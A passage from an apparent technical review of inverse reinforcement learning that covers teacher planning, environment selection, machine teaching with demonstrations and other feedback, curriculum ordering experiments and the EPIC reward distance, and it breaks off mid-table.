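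Part of the disagreement is about what this second result means. One view is that the path hardly matters if almost every ordinary run ends in the same place, even if a deliberate intervention could redirect it. The opposing view is that simple interventions can reliably produce outcomes that random variation almost never would. The second view seems more relevant to curricula, because a planned order is a deliberate intervention. A carefully chosen order could still matter even if random seeds are shown to make no difference.

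The proofs show that the nearest-point learner with inequalities is path-dependent and that the smallest-norm rule is not. Experiments are needed to determine which one a large network resembles, including the measurements of order effects in a later section.

### When planning a sequence gains nothing

Sheller and Shafto identify conditions under which, for a teacher who controls the sequence of examples, planning very far ahead is equivalent to not planning at all.

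In their model, the learner spreads its belief over a finite set of hypotheses, and the teacher wants it to believe one of them. In each round, the teacher picks an example at random, favouring examples that point to the target given what the learner currently believes. The learner knows that the teacher chooses this way and updates accordingly. Let $p_d$ be the probability that a teacher who doesn't plan picks example $d$. A teacher who plans $N$ rounds ahead also considers $E_N(d)$, the expected payoff $N$ rounds after showing $d$. When payoffs are positive, the new probability is essentially

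$$\pi_N(d)=\frac{p_d\,E_N(d)}{\sum_{d'}p_{d'}\,E_N(d')}.$$

If $E_N(d)$ approaches the same non-zero limit for every example as $N$ grows, it cancels and leaves $p_d$. Suppose two examples have $p_d$ of 0.6 and 0.4. With expected payoffs of 0.9 and 0.8, planning raises the first probability to 0.63. Further into the future, with expected payoffs of 0.99 and 0.98, the first probability is 0.602. The condition holds when the payoff is the learner's belief in the target, because this learner's belief tends to 1 whichever example comes first.

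Sheller and Shafto simulated shorter plans with two hypotheses and three possible examples, and averaged the results over 1,500 randomly generated problems. Planning up to four rounds ahead made only a marginal difference, and it made no difference when the teacher always picked the highest-scoring example instead of choosing at random.

Planning did harm when the teacher's main aim was to steer the learner away from one wrong hypothesis. When Sheller and Shafto gave distance from that hypothesis ten times the weight of closeness to the target, teachers who planned one or two rounds ahead reduced the learner's belief in the target. The danger is greatest when the wrong hypothesis resembles the target, because the same examples support both. For instance, a teacher who wants above all to stop the learner from mistaking a driver who loves scenery for one who hates traffic might avoid ordinary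 mornings, which fit both, and leave the learner believing that the driver has no preferences. Planning further ahead reduced the harm, as the theorem suggests.

The theorem requires a learner that eventually reaches the truth from any starting point. The nearest-point learner lacks this property, so planning can help. Suppose a teacher wants it to learn $(1.5,0.5)$ from the constraints $x\ge1$ and $x+y\ge2$. Showing $x\ge1$ first takes it to $(1,0)$, and showing $x+y\ge2$ first takes it to $(1,1)$. These points are equally far from the target, so a teacher who looks one step ahead has no reason to prefer either, but one who looks two steps ahead starts with $x\ge1$ because the learner never moves again after reaching $(1,1)$.

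## Experiments that choose which environments to learn from

Demonstrations in a second environment can rule out rewards that the first could not, but an experimenter usually has several candidate environments and can collect only a few demonstrations. Researchers have simulated two ways of choosing, one in which the learner picks the environments without knowing the reward and one in which a teacher who knows the reward picks them.

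### Looking for the largest expected loss

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) studied a learner that picks one environment per round, choosing the one where it predicts its current reward estimate will perform worst. It then observes the demonstrator act there and updates the estimate.

The learner starts from a belief $P$ over rewards. For an environment $T$ and a policy $\pi$, it calculates how much return $\pi$ would lose compared with the best policy, averaged over that belief:

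$$\mathrm{BR}(T,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim P}\big[V^*_{R,T}-V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big].$$

In each environment, it then finds the policy with the smallest expected loss. This is the optimal policy for the mean of the belief, because the return of a policy is linear in the reward. Finally, it picks the environment where even this policy has a large expected loss:

$$T_{\text{next}}=\arg\max_T\,\min_\pi\,\mathrm{BR}(T,\pi).$$

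Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to the driver loving scenery and to her hating traffic. On an ordinary morning, the coast road is best in both cases, so the expected loss is 0. On a holiday, the coast road has a loss of 1 if she hates traffic and the highway has a loss of 1 if she loves scenery, so either choice has an expected loss of 0.5. The learner therefore chooses to observe her on a holiday. If she is soft-optimal and takes the coast road, the probability that she loves scenery rises to 73%, and the expected loss on another holiday falls to 0.27.

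Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that once the largest expected loss on the list reaches zero, the mean reward gives optimal behaviour in every environment on the list, provided the belief includes the true reward. The learner may still not know the reward. For example, if the list contains only ordinary mornings, the expected loss is zero from the start.

The criterion ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect behaviour, such as the reward of a state that no optimal policy would visit in any available environment. It also tends not to select environments where the demonstrator can achieve nothing, because all policies perform about equally badly there.

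### Exact and approximate versions

For small problems, the learner can use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In each round, this version (ED-BIRL) samples rewards from the posterior given all the demonstrations so far and uses the samples as its belief. If the experimenter can change the transitions in each state independently, the algorithm sweeps repeatedly through the states and picks the transitions in each one that most increase the expected loss, so it doesn't have to list every combination.

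Larger problems, such as controlling a simulated robot, need an approximation. ED-AIRL trains a separate AIRL reward on the demonstrations from each environment and uses these rewards, equally weighted, in place of a posterior. It also trains one joint reward on all the demonstrations, with a single reward network $g$ and a different shaping network $h$ for each environment, since potential shaping depends on the environment. The algorithm then picks the environment where the joint reward's policy loses the most, as measured by the separate rewards.

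Disagreement between the separate rewards is only a rough measure of uncertainty. Each reward comes from a single environment, so they may all share an error that can't be detected in any of those environments. The method is also slow, because the number of policies it must train grows with the square of the number of rounds. Five rounds took between half a day and a day on one machine, depending on the robot.

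Both versions fit their final reward to all the demonstrations together, so any advantage over random choice comes from which environments they choose, not from their order.

### Results in mazes and simulated robots

Kleine Buening and colleagues first tested ED-BIRL in a maze with three goal squares worth 1 each and strips of lava worth −1. The learner could move the obstacles but not the goals or the lava, and it saw two demonstrations in each maze it chose. After three mazes, it had found all the goals and all the lava. A learner that saw the same maze three times found only the nearest goal, because the demonstrator never had a reason to go to the others. Placing obstacles at random also failed to reveal all the goals, and sometimes left the demonstrator no route to any of them. In a second maze, ED-BIRL again found every goal but only some of the lava. Random placement still missed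 goals there after eight mazes, even though the researchers had excluded layouts that trapped the demonstrator.

They then tested ED-AIRL on a continuous maze and four simulated robots. For each task, they built 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 different ones for testing, by adding walls to the maze or changing gravity and the robot's body. Each method used 50 demonstrations in total. ED-AIRL spread them over ten chosen environments in the maze and five in the robot tasks. One comparison method used the same number of environments but picked them at random. Ordinary AIRL and GAIL, an adversarial method that imitates behaviour without extracting a reward, used demonstrations from the original environment only. For the methods that learn a reward, the researchers used that reward to train a new policy in each test environment, then scored the policy with the true reward. In the table,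 a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100, and the ± figures are standard errors.

| Test environments | Chosen (ED-AIRL) | Random choice | One environment (AIRL) | Imitation (GAIL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 | 17 ± 1 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 | 34 ± 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 | −6 ± 1 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 | 110 ± 1 |
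| Ant | −86 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 | −97 ± 5 | 75 ± 4 |

The random-choice column helps separate the benefit of seeing several environments from the benefit of choosing them well. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, seeing several environments raised the average score by more than 20 points, and choosing them well added nothing. In the continuous maze and Swimmer, choosing them well added 18 and 16 points, although the Swimmer scores varied a lot between runs.

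Swimmer is also a weak test of reward transfer. Imitation did better than every reward learner, so the changes in gravity and body shape evidently didn't require different behaviour. In Ant, all three reward learners did worse than a random policy. AIRL is known to fail on the standard version of this robot, and choosing better environments could not make up for that.

In the continuous maze, the demonstrator always collected three targets in the same order, and AIRL, trained on a single environment, learned to reward that order. If a wall blocked the first target, the learned reward penalised the agent for collecting the others. More demonstrations from the original maze brought no significant improvement. ED-AIRL learned a reward that didn't favour any particular order, and scored about 65 on the demonstration environments after 25 demonstrations, where its score levelled off.

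### Choosing by information instead of loss

The algorithm from Villin and colleagues picks the environment that offers the most information about the least certain parts of the reward. Villin and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the expected-loss rule, compared the two rules. In each trial, the learner had 10 environments with 20 states and saw 100 demonstrations. They then measured its worst loss across 1,000 environments it had never seen.

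The benefit of choosing depended on how the 10 environments differed. When they all gave the same information about the reward, no method of choosing had an advantage. When every pair differed by about the same amount, cycling through the list gave a worst loss of 0.032, against 0.033 for the expected-loss rule and 0.029 for the information rule. The methods differed more when some environments were much alike and others unusual. Cycling then gave a worst loss of 0.196, the expected-loss rule 0.165 and the information rule 0.126. The information rule's figures leave out the opening phase that the proof requires, in which the rule cycles through every environment. With that phase included, its losses were 0.029 and 0.136.

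A reward learned in one fixed environment gave losses of 0.182 and 0.244 in the two kinds of varied set. Behaviour cloning from one environment did slightly better, with losses of 0.150 and 0.200. An inferred reward may therefore transfer worse than a copied policy if the demonstrations come from only one environment.

In a set of 100 random mazes, the information rule needed 20 demonstrations to match cycling with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal, which the expected-loss rule is meant to avoid. A soft-optimal demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, so the learner can infer that all reachable squares are equally good. The maze can therefore help the learner rule out goal locations, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had described unsolvable mazes as giving no information.

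Villin and colleagues also describe a version that picks every environment before seeing any demonstrations, by calculating the information each would provide if all rewards were zero. This would suit an experimenter who has to build the environments in advance.

### A teacher who knows the reward

In machine teaching, a teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that leads a learner to a known target. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) applies this idea to demonstrations in a single environment. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$, and that the demonstrator is optimal.

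Their central concept is the *behavioural equivalence class* of a policy, which contains all the weights $w$ that make the policy optimal. This is the feasible reward set from Ng and Russell's condition, rewritten in terms of features. Let $\mu^{(s,a)}$ be the expected discounted feature totals when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy from then on. The class contains every $w$ that satisfies

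$$w^\top\big(\mu^{(s,a)}-\mu^{(s,b)}\big)\ge0$$

for every state $s$, every action $a$ the policy may take there and every alternative $b$. On the driver's ordinary mornings, the only inequality is $w_s-w_t\ge0$.

A demonstration imposes the inequalities only for the states it passes through, so some demonstrations constrain the reward more than others. Brown and Niekum give the example of a small grid with white and grey cells. One optimal route shows only that neither colour has a positive reward and that grey is no better than white. A route that starts in the top right corner and detours around the grey cell imposes every inequality that the full policy does.

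Finding the smallest set of demonstrations that imposes all the inequalities is a *set cover* problem. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, SCOT, first removes any inequality that the others imply. It then repeatedly adds the demonstration that covers the most inequalities not yet covered. If the smallest complete set contains $k$ demonstrations, SCOT's first $k$ picks cover at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the non-redundant inequalities, by a general result about greedy coverage.

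An earlier algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes is designed to shrink the volume of the feasible set instead. This can go wrong when the demonstrator shows two equally good actions in the same state. The two inequalities then combine into an equation, which flattens the feasible set and reduces its volume to zero, even if many rewards still fit. On 20 random grids with eight features, the volume method in its most accurate setting stopped after an average of 8 state-action pairs, and the learner chose the wrong action in 19% of states. SCOT used 17 pairs, and the learner was wrong in 0.7% of states. SCOT took about one second per grid, and the volume method took almost three hours.

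Brown and Niekum also built a learner that assumes its demonstrations were chosen to teach it. It favours rewards for which the demonstrations are both optimal behaviour and a good choice for teaching. For example, to show that the right-hand end of a row is always the best place, a good teacher would start at the far left and walk the whole way. If the learner sees a less informative walk, it infers that the right-hand end is probably not always best. In a simulated ball-sorting task, this learner needed fewer of SCOT's demonstrations than standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did.

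### When no lesson in one environment is enough

SCOT ensures that the learner behaves well in the environment where it was taught. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, show why it may not behave well in another environment. They also allow three kinds of feedback besides demonstrations. In a *comparison*, a person says which of two trajectories is better. In a *correction*, the person improves a robot's trajectory from the same starting point. An *emergency stop* means that staying put is better than letting the robot carry on. With an error-free teacher, all of them give inequalities of the form $w^\top(\Phi^+-\Phi^-)\ge0$, where $\Phi^+$ and $\Phi^-$ are the discounted feature totals of the better and worse trajectories.

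Let $V_1$ be the span of all differences in feature totals between trajectories possible in environment 1, and define $V_2$ the same way for environment 2. The theorem is that if $V_2$ contains a direction outside $V_1$, some reward agrees with all the feedback a perfect teacher could give in environment 1 but contradicts some of the teacher's feedback in environment 2.

To prove this, Larian and colleagues take a direction $u$ that is perpendicular to everything in $V_1$ but not to everything in $V_2$. Adding any multiple of $u$ to the true weights leaves every ranking in environment 1 unchanged, but a large enough multiple with the right sign reverses a ranking in environment 2.

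For the driver, the two roads differ by $(1,-1)$ on ordinary mornings and by $(1,1)$ on holidays. We can take $u=(-1,-1)$, which is perpendicular to $(1,-1)$. If the true weights are $(1,0)$, adding $u$ gives $(0,-1)$, so the theorem's construction turns a driver who cares only about scenery into one who cares only about avoiding traffic.

The condition is sufficient for ambiguity but not necessary, because inequalities usually leave a range of weights even when the trajectories span every direction. This range depends on the layout. Larian and colleagues drew the sets of feasible weights for 200 random six-cell grids with two features, and these sets ranged from a thin wedge to a much larger region. They also give a pair of layouts in which every reward that fits the first also fits the second, but some rewards fit only the second, so a teacher who could use only one layout should use the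 first.

### Demonstrations compared with other feedback

The theorem holds even when the teacher can rank every pair of trajectories in environment 1, so a different type of feedback cannot replace a second environment. The type of feedback does affect how quickly the feasible set shrinks within one environment.

Larian and colleagues measured what share of possible weights remained in one six-cell grid after 1 to 20 random queries of each type. Demonstrations left the smallest share at every number of queries. A single demonstration shows that the chosen action is at least as good as every alternative in each state along the way, whereas a comparison gives only one inequality. Comparisons came close to demonstrations after 15 to 20 queries. With corrections and emergency stops, the share levelled off much higher because repeated queries kept giving similar inequalities.

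With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow the set the most. Demonstrations only show that the best trajectory beats the others from the same start, while comparisons can also rank two inferior ones. In the earlier three-state example, one comparison between a trajectory that stays in B and one that stays in C would show which the agent prefers. Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons leave a strictly smaller set than each other type of feedback, provided that type leaves at least one ranking undetermined. The proof applies to unlimited feedback, a limit their simulations didn't reach.

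The budget counts queries, not the teacher's effort. A person may answer a comparison in a few seconds, while a good demonstration can take much longer. The advantage of demonstrations also depends on the demonstrator being optimal, because one careless action would impose several false inequalities at once.

### Choosing environments and then feedback

Larian and colleagues extend SCOT to teach across several environments in two stages. Their algorithm, HSCOT, first lists every distinct inequality that the available feedback could provide in any training environment. It then repeatedly adds the environment that provides the most inequalities not yet covered, until the chosen environments cover them all. In the second stage, it picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same greedy way.

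Suppose environment P covers inequalities 1 to 4, Q covers 3 to 5, and R covers 5 and 6. The algorithm picks P first because it covers the most. Q would then add only one new inequality and R would add two, so the algorithm picks R and never uses Q. If one demonstration in P covers inequalities 1 to 3 and another covers 3 and 4, the second stage picks both, then picks the demonstrations from R that it needs to cover 5 and 6.

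The researchers tested HSCOT in two simulated domains with deterministic transitions. GridWorld consists of six-by-six grids, and in LavaMiniGrid the agent has to reach a goal without touching lava. Each domain had 50 environments with the same true reward but different layouts. Ten were kept out of teaching and used for testing. The comparison method drew its feedback at random from the training environments, with the same number of queries. For both methods, a maximum-margin algorithm fitted one reward to all the feedback at once, so this experiment also measures the effect of selection, not sequence. The researchers repeated the procedure ten times, with new environments each time.

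In GridWorld, HSCOT's rewards had zero regret in the held-out environments for all four types of feedback. In LavaMiniGrid, the regret was close to zero. Random teaching left some regret in both domains and covered only a small fraction of the inequalities. With demonstrations, HSCOT used 4.9 environments on average across the two domains, and random teaching used 6.2. With emergency stops, HSCOT used 8.9 and random teaching used 11.0. Since random teaching used more environments, the number of environments alone can't explain its higher regret.

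Larian and colleagues attribute HSCOT's advantage largely to its choice of environments. The experiment doesn't isolate this, because HSCOT also picks the feedback within each environment. A method that chose environments carefully but drew feedback at random would separate the two effects. Coverage is also an imperfect measure of ambiguity, since the list of inequalities leaves out duplicates but may include some that others already imply.

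Emergency stops were the weakest form of feedback. In one set of 50 LavaMiniGrid environments, HSCOT's reward had an average regret of 0.188 when it used only stops, and zero with each of the other types. But under random teaching in that domain, stops did better than comparisons. Stops tend to happen just before the robot enters the lava, the most important thing to learn about, while the two random trajectories in a comparison rarely differ in whether they touch it.

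These results depend on a linear reward with known features, small worlds, and a teacher who makes no errors and knows the true reward. HSCOT needs that reward to work out which inequalities are true, so it can't help a researcher trying to discover what someone values.

A teacher who knows the reward can still serve as a benchmark for learners that have to choose for themselves. Brown and Niekum used SCOT this way in single environments, comparing its sequence of demonstrations with three rules for choosing where to ask for the next demonstration, on 100 random grids. One rule chose a state at random, another chose the state where the learner was least sure which action was best, and the third chose the state where the learner's current reward estimate risked the largest loss. All three did about equally well at first. The second rule ended up no better than random choice, while the third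 did best and came close to SCOT.

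## Experiments that put demonstrations in order of difficulty

The learners in the previous experiments fitted one reward to all their demonstrations together, so the order made no difference. Other researchers have given easy-to-hard curricula to learners that update as they go. The successful curricula made learning faster or raised the learner's return. None of these experiments directly measured whether the order changed which reward the learner learned.

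### Ranking a fixed pool of demonstrations

Troussard, Pignat and colleagues (2020) ran the best-controlled of these experiments in *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They showed the learner each demonstration from a fixed pool exactly once and varied only the order.

Their learner uses the maximum entropy method one demonstration at a time. If $\mu_\xi$ is the demonstration's discounted feature totals and $\mu_t$ is what the learner's current policy would collect on average, the update is

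$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\tfrac1t\,(\mu_\xi-\mu_t).$$

The teacher knows the true weights $w^*$ but can't see the learner's weights. When the squared distance between $w_{t+1}$ and $w^*$ is expanded, the only term this teacher can calculate and influence is $-\tfrac2t\,w^{*\top}\mu_\xi$. This term is lowest for demonstrations with a high true reward, so the teacher shows those first. A second curriculum ranks demonstrations by their probability under the soft-optimal policy for the true weights. In the grid tasks, the teacher begins with routes that start close to a goal.

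Troussard and colleagues used 100 demonstrations for each of three 20-by-20 grids and 81 for a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They repeated each condition about 200 times from random starting weights. The table gives 100 times the distance between the learner's feature totals and the teacher's after one pass.

| Task | Random order | Highest reward first | Most probable first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid 1 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
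| Grid 2 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Grid 3 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Hanoi | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Both curricula cut the error by roughly 40 to 50% on the grids. The gain on the puzzle is less certain because the results there varied by about ±1.2.

They also tried the curriculum in reverse, which none of the other studies below did. Their tables of final errors leave this condition out, but they describe its effect on a robot arm that carries a ball in a spoon and drops it in a cup. After one update, the policy learned in curriculum order went straight to the cup, while the one learned in reverse order passed through many other positions first. Order can therefore change early behaviour even when the pool of demonstrations is the same.

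The step size probably explains much of this. It shrinks as $1/t$, so the first demonstration gets 100 times the weight of the hundredth, and the first ten of 100 get 56% of the total. Changing the order therefore changes each demonstration's weight. This would also explain why the curriculum helped most when the demonstrations were poor, since ranking the highest rewards first puts the least damaged demonstrations where the steps are largest. When 30% of the demonstrator's actions were random, the error on Grid 3 rose from 4.7 to 8.9 in random order, but only from 2.2 to 2.5 with the highest rewards first. With an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts its own step sizes, the curricula no longer beat the baselines.

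This learner maximises a concave likelihood, so if a single set of weights fits best, the learner should reach it after many passes with shrinking steps, whatever the order of the demonstrations. The table shows how far the learner gets in one pass.

The table also doesn't show whether the learned weights differ, because different weights can produce the same feature totals. Troussard and colleagues also compared returns on Grid 3, where the error was 3.7 in random order and 3.0 with either curriculum, but different weights can produce the same return too.

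In the *self-paced* version, the learner selects demonstrations from the whole pool at each step. It uses only those whose probability under its current policy is above a threshold, which it gradually lowers. Its final error was 2.1 on Grid 3 and 2.8 on the puzzle, compared with 4.7 and 5.0 for a learner that used the whole pool at every step. The self-paced learner leaves some demonstrations out of its early updates and reuses others, so the gain comes from both selection and order.

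For the robot task, a person guided the arm through 33 demonstrations. The curriculum's advantage over random order was smaller on this task than in the simulations. Troussard and colleagues suggest that the person may have acted on intuition rather than maximising any reward in the simplified model of the task.

### A teacher who watches the learner

A teacher who can see the learner's policy can adapt to its progress. Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, define the difficulty of a demonstration for a given policy as one divided by the product of that policy's action probabilities along the demonstration. A demonstration is hard for a learner who would be unlikely to behave that way. The teacher picks the one with the highest ratio

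$$\frac{\text{difficulty for the learner}}{\text{difficulty for the teacher}}=\prod_t\frac{\pi^{\text{teacher}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi^{\text{learner}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

Suppose the target is the scenery-loving driver with weights $(1,0)$, who takes the coast road on 73% of both ordinary mornings and holidays. A learner that has seen only ordinary mornings has learned the weights $(0.5,-0.5)$. It predicts that the driver takes the coast road on 73% of ordinary mornings but 50% of holidays. The ratio for a coast-road trip is 1 on an ordinary morning and 1.46 on a holiday, so the teacher shows a holiday trip.

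If transitions are deterministic and the reward is linear, the probability of a demonstration is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\mu_\xi)$, where $\theta$ is the vector of reward weights and $\mu_\xi$ is the demonstration's feature vector. The log of the ratio is then $(\theta^*-\theta_t)^\top\mu_\xi$ plus a constant, where $\theta^*$ is the target weights and $\theta_t$ is the learner's. The teacher therefore chooses the demonstration whose features extend furthest in the direction from the learner's weights to the target weights, and does not need to know how the learner updates its weights. Yengera and colleagues use this to prove that, for small steps, the learner makes more progress on average from demonstrations that are hard for it and easy for the teacher.

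A second theorem says that the learner gets within $\varepsilon$ of the target weights after $O(\log(1/\varepsilon))$ demonstrations, so each extra decimal place takes about the same number of demonstrations. This guarantee can't hold for every set of demonstrations. If the teacher only has ordinary mornings to show, a learner at $(0.5,-0.5)$ already predicts them perfectly, so it stays 0.71 away from the target $(1,0)$ whatever order they are shown in. Yengera and colleagues therefore assume that there is always a demonstration whose feature totals point from the learner's weights towards the target, apart from a limited deviation.

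The proof's other conditions are too strong for the theorem to be useful. Let $L$ be the largest possible length of a demonstration's feature totals, $\Delta$ the largest deviation from the ideal direction, $z$ the learner's largest distance from the target during teaching, and $\eta$ the largest step size. The proof also uses a minimum rate of progress $\beta$, which is at most $\eta L/z$. Among other things, it requires $\eta(\Delta+L)\le1$ and $4\eta(\Delta+L)\le\varepsilon^2\beta^2$. Combining these gives

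$$\varepsilon^2\;\ge\;\frac{4\eta(\Delta+L)}{\beta^2}\;\ge\;\frac{4z^2(\Delta+L)}{\eta L^2}\;\ge\;\frac{4z^2(\Delta+L)^2}{L^2}\;\ge\;4z^2.$$

So the theorem only covers values of $\varepsilon$ at least twice the learner's starting distance from the target, which means the learner is already within $\varepsilon$ of the target before it sees any demonstrations. A tighter proof might remove this limitation. For now, the case for the strategy rests on the first theorem and the experiments.

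Yengera and colleagues tested the strategy in a driving simulation with 40 short, two-lane roads of eight types. Some had stones or grass, and others had pedestrians or police. The learner had already practised on one type or on four. At each step, the teacher picked a starting point and showed the demonstrations that began there. The researchers measured the learner's expected return under the true reward and averaged it over ten runs.

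Their teacher consistently did better than random choice, Brown and Niekum's SCOT, and versions of itself that used only one of the two difficulty scores. It did about as well as an earlier teacher that needs access to the true reward, from *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019). Both teachers concentrated on skills the learner lacked. For example, when the learner had already learned four types of road, the earlier teacher mostly chose roads with grass, pedestrians or carpool lanes.

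These gains can't be attributed to order alone, because the teacher also decides which roads to show and how often. In one run, it returned to crowded highways after the learner's driving there had got worse. One could separate the effect of order from that of selection by recording the demonstrations the teacher chose, shuffling them, and giving them to a new learner.

The experiment also shows that teaching a learner the target reward weights can fail to give the highest return. Another teacher had access to the target weights and the learner's update rule, and chose demonstrations to bring the learner's weights as close to the target as possible. Its learners earned a lower return than those taught by the difficulty-based teacher, and did especially badly if they had already learned four road types. The reward was not linear in its weights, and Yengera and colleagues note that forcing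 a learner with such a reward towards fixed weights needn't produce good behaviour.

### Curricula that change how the learner practises

Many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward and training a policy on it. A curriculum can make the policy training easier without changing the demonstrations.

Shen, Li and Lin (2022), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid-weight Trust-region Optimization and Curriculum Learning*, trained a simulated self-driving car with a curriculum that limits how many steps the car may drive in each practice run. The limit starts low and rises when the latest reward update passes a test of progress and the car can drive safely for long enough. The expert's trajectories, which come from a planning algorithm, stay the same throughout.

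The full system also includes hand-set starting weights for some features, a limit on how fast those weights can change, and extra training on crashes. To see what the curriculum adds, we can compare two versions that have the weight limits but not the crash training. Each result combines three training runs, with 100 tests.

| Measure | Without curriculum | With curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven, open space | 236 m | 254 m |
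| Distance driven, street with static obstacles | 140 m | 306 m |
| Distance driven, street with obstacles and traffic | 134 m | 203 m |
| Collisions in 10,000 steps, open space | 33 | 25 |
| Collisions in 10,000 steps, static obstacles | 41 | 30 |
| Collisions in 10,000 steps, obstacles and traffic | 93 | 78 |

The curriculum reduced collisions by 16% to 27%. The paper's headline figure of 48% is relative to the original algorithm, which lacks both the curriculum and the weight limits. Shen and colleagues also report that the curriculum reached a comparable score 2.8 times faster.

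Each new round of training starts from the previous policy, so a car that has learned to drive 100 steps safely keeps that skill when the limit rises. This could produce all the gains in the table even if the inferred reward were the same.

The length of the learner's practice runs could also affect the reward. Shen and colleagues found that the original algorithm gave collisions a weight of only −0.000005. The untrained car crashed early, so the algorithm compared the car's short runs with the expert's long ones, and differences in other features far outweighed the difference in collisions. A curriculum changes the length of the learner's runs and might change the weights in this way, but the ablation reports only driving performance.

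*Curricular Subgoals for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2023) divides each task into stages. Five networks estimate the value of each state along an expert's trajectory. The first state where the disagreement between their estimates jumps to more than five times its running average becomes the next subgoal. The agent trains with a reward for reaching that subgoal, and then the algorithm selects another. In a roundabout task, the subgoals were, in order, the entrance, the first exit and the second exit, where the car had to leave.

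With 25 expert trajectories and five random seeds, the agent completed an average of 74% to 92% of the route in four driving tasks. The best earlier method completed 13% to 52%. Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on a reward for getting closer to the destination, and it completed only 6% to 11%. That reward was closely related to the score, so a low score may reflect how hard it is to train a policy rather than a poorly inferred reward.

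Their experiments don't isolate the effect of order either, because the ablation keeps the subgoals and removes a learned bonus that encourages expert-like actions. The method also uses a different reward at each stage, so it's hard to say which single reward the curriculum led the agent to infer.

### Starting on a smaller grid

Vlasenko (2023), in *What are the implications of Curriculum Learning strategy on IRL methods?*, applied a curriculum to AIRL, an adversarial method that trains a reward network and a policy together. The results are preliminary because this is a bachelor's thesis with three to five runs per condition, but Vlasenko reports failures as well as successes.

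The agent walks across a grid to a target. Each tile gives a random reward between −1 and 1 on the first visit, and the agent can see the rewards of nearby tiles. In the main experiment, AIRL trained for 200,000 steps on a five-by-five grid and then for 800,000 on a ten-by-ten grid. The baseline spent all one million steps on the large grid. The curriculum neared its final return about twice as fast as the baseline. Spending only 100,000 steps on the small grid helped less, and 300,000 was probably more than necessary.

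Both the policy and the reward network carry over to the large grid, and a policy from the small grid can already walk to a target and collect points on the way. Two runs with identical reward networks could therefore have very different returns on the large grid. This weakens Vlasenko's argument that, because AIRL's policy trains only on the inferred reward, the return reflects that reward's quality. A programming fix in the same project raised the return from about −1.5 to 3, compared with 3.9 for the expert, which also suggests that return depends heavily on details of training.

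The curriculum learner also had more information than the baseline, because each stage had its own 50,000 steps of expert demonstrations and the baseline never saw those from the small grid. The true reward also differed slightly between the grids, since the penalty for running out of time was 7.5 points on the small grid and 15 on the large one.

Vlasenko then repeated the comparison with very little data. The baseline learner had 50 steps of expert demonstrations on the large grid, and the curriculum learner had those plus 50 steps on the small grid. Over five runs, the curriculum learner's average return was higher than the return of any baseline run, but it only matched that of a learner with 100 steps on the large grid. The result is therefore evidence that extra data helps, but not that the order does. In this test, 50 steps from the small grid helped about as much as 50 more from the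 large one, which is useful if small-grid demonstrations are easier to collect.

Other curricula were less successful, which suggests that starting with easier material doesn't reliably help, even in this small world. One started with 500 steps from a weaker demonstrator and did better than the baseline on average, but the baseline's results varied too much for a firm conclusion, and training on the weaker demonstrations alone also worked fairly well. Another, modelled on Shen and colleagues' method, raised the time limit in ten stages from 2 steps to 30 and led to slower learning than the baseline. Two more began with special reward patterns, such as a strip of positive tiles, and made no significant difference.

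### Separating the reward from the policy

An experimenter could test whether order affects the inferred reward by training two learners from the same starting weights on the same demonstrations, shown the same number of times but in opposite orders. They would then discard each learner's policy and train a new one from scratch on the learned reward, so that no skills carry over from the curriculum. Testing the new policies in environments not used in training would reveal differences between the rewards that affect behavior there.

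Measuring return in a few test environments can still fail to reveal a difference between rewards. The nearest-point learner's two possible rewards, $(1.5,0.5)$ and $(1,1)$, led to different choices only when the options were one scenic mile and two quiet ones. Comparing the rewards directly avoids having to guess which test would reveal the difference.

Subtracting one reward from the other won't work, because potential shaping and rescaling change the numbers without changing which behaviour is best. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores both. It has three steps:

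1. Replace each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping:

$$C(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions from fixed distributions. If we add $v(s)-\gamma v(s')$ to $R$, the extra terms cancel.

2. Calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions over a chosen set of transitions. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't affect it.

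3. Convert the correlation into the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Take the two-state environment with the door open and a discount factor of 0.5. Suppose the true reward is 1 in A and 0 in B. Reward X is twice the true reward plus shaping with $v=(0,4)$, and reward Y gives 1 for every change of state. Averaging over both states equally gives:

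| Move | True | X | Y | True, standard | X, standard | Y, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
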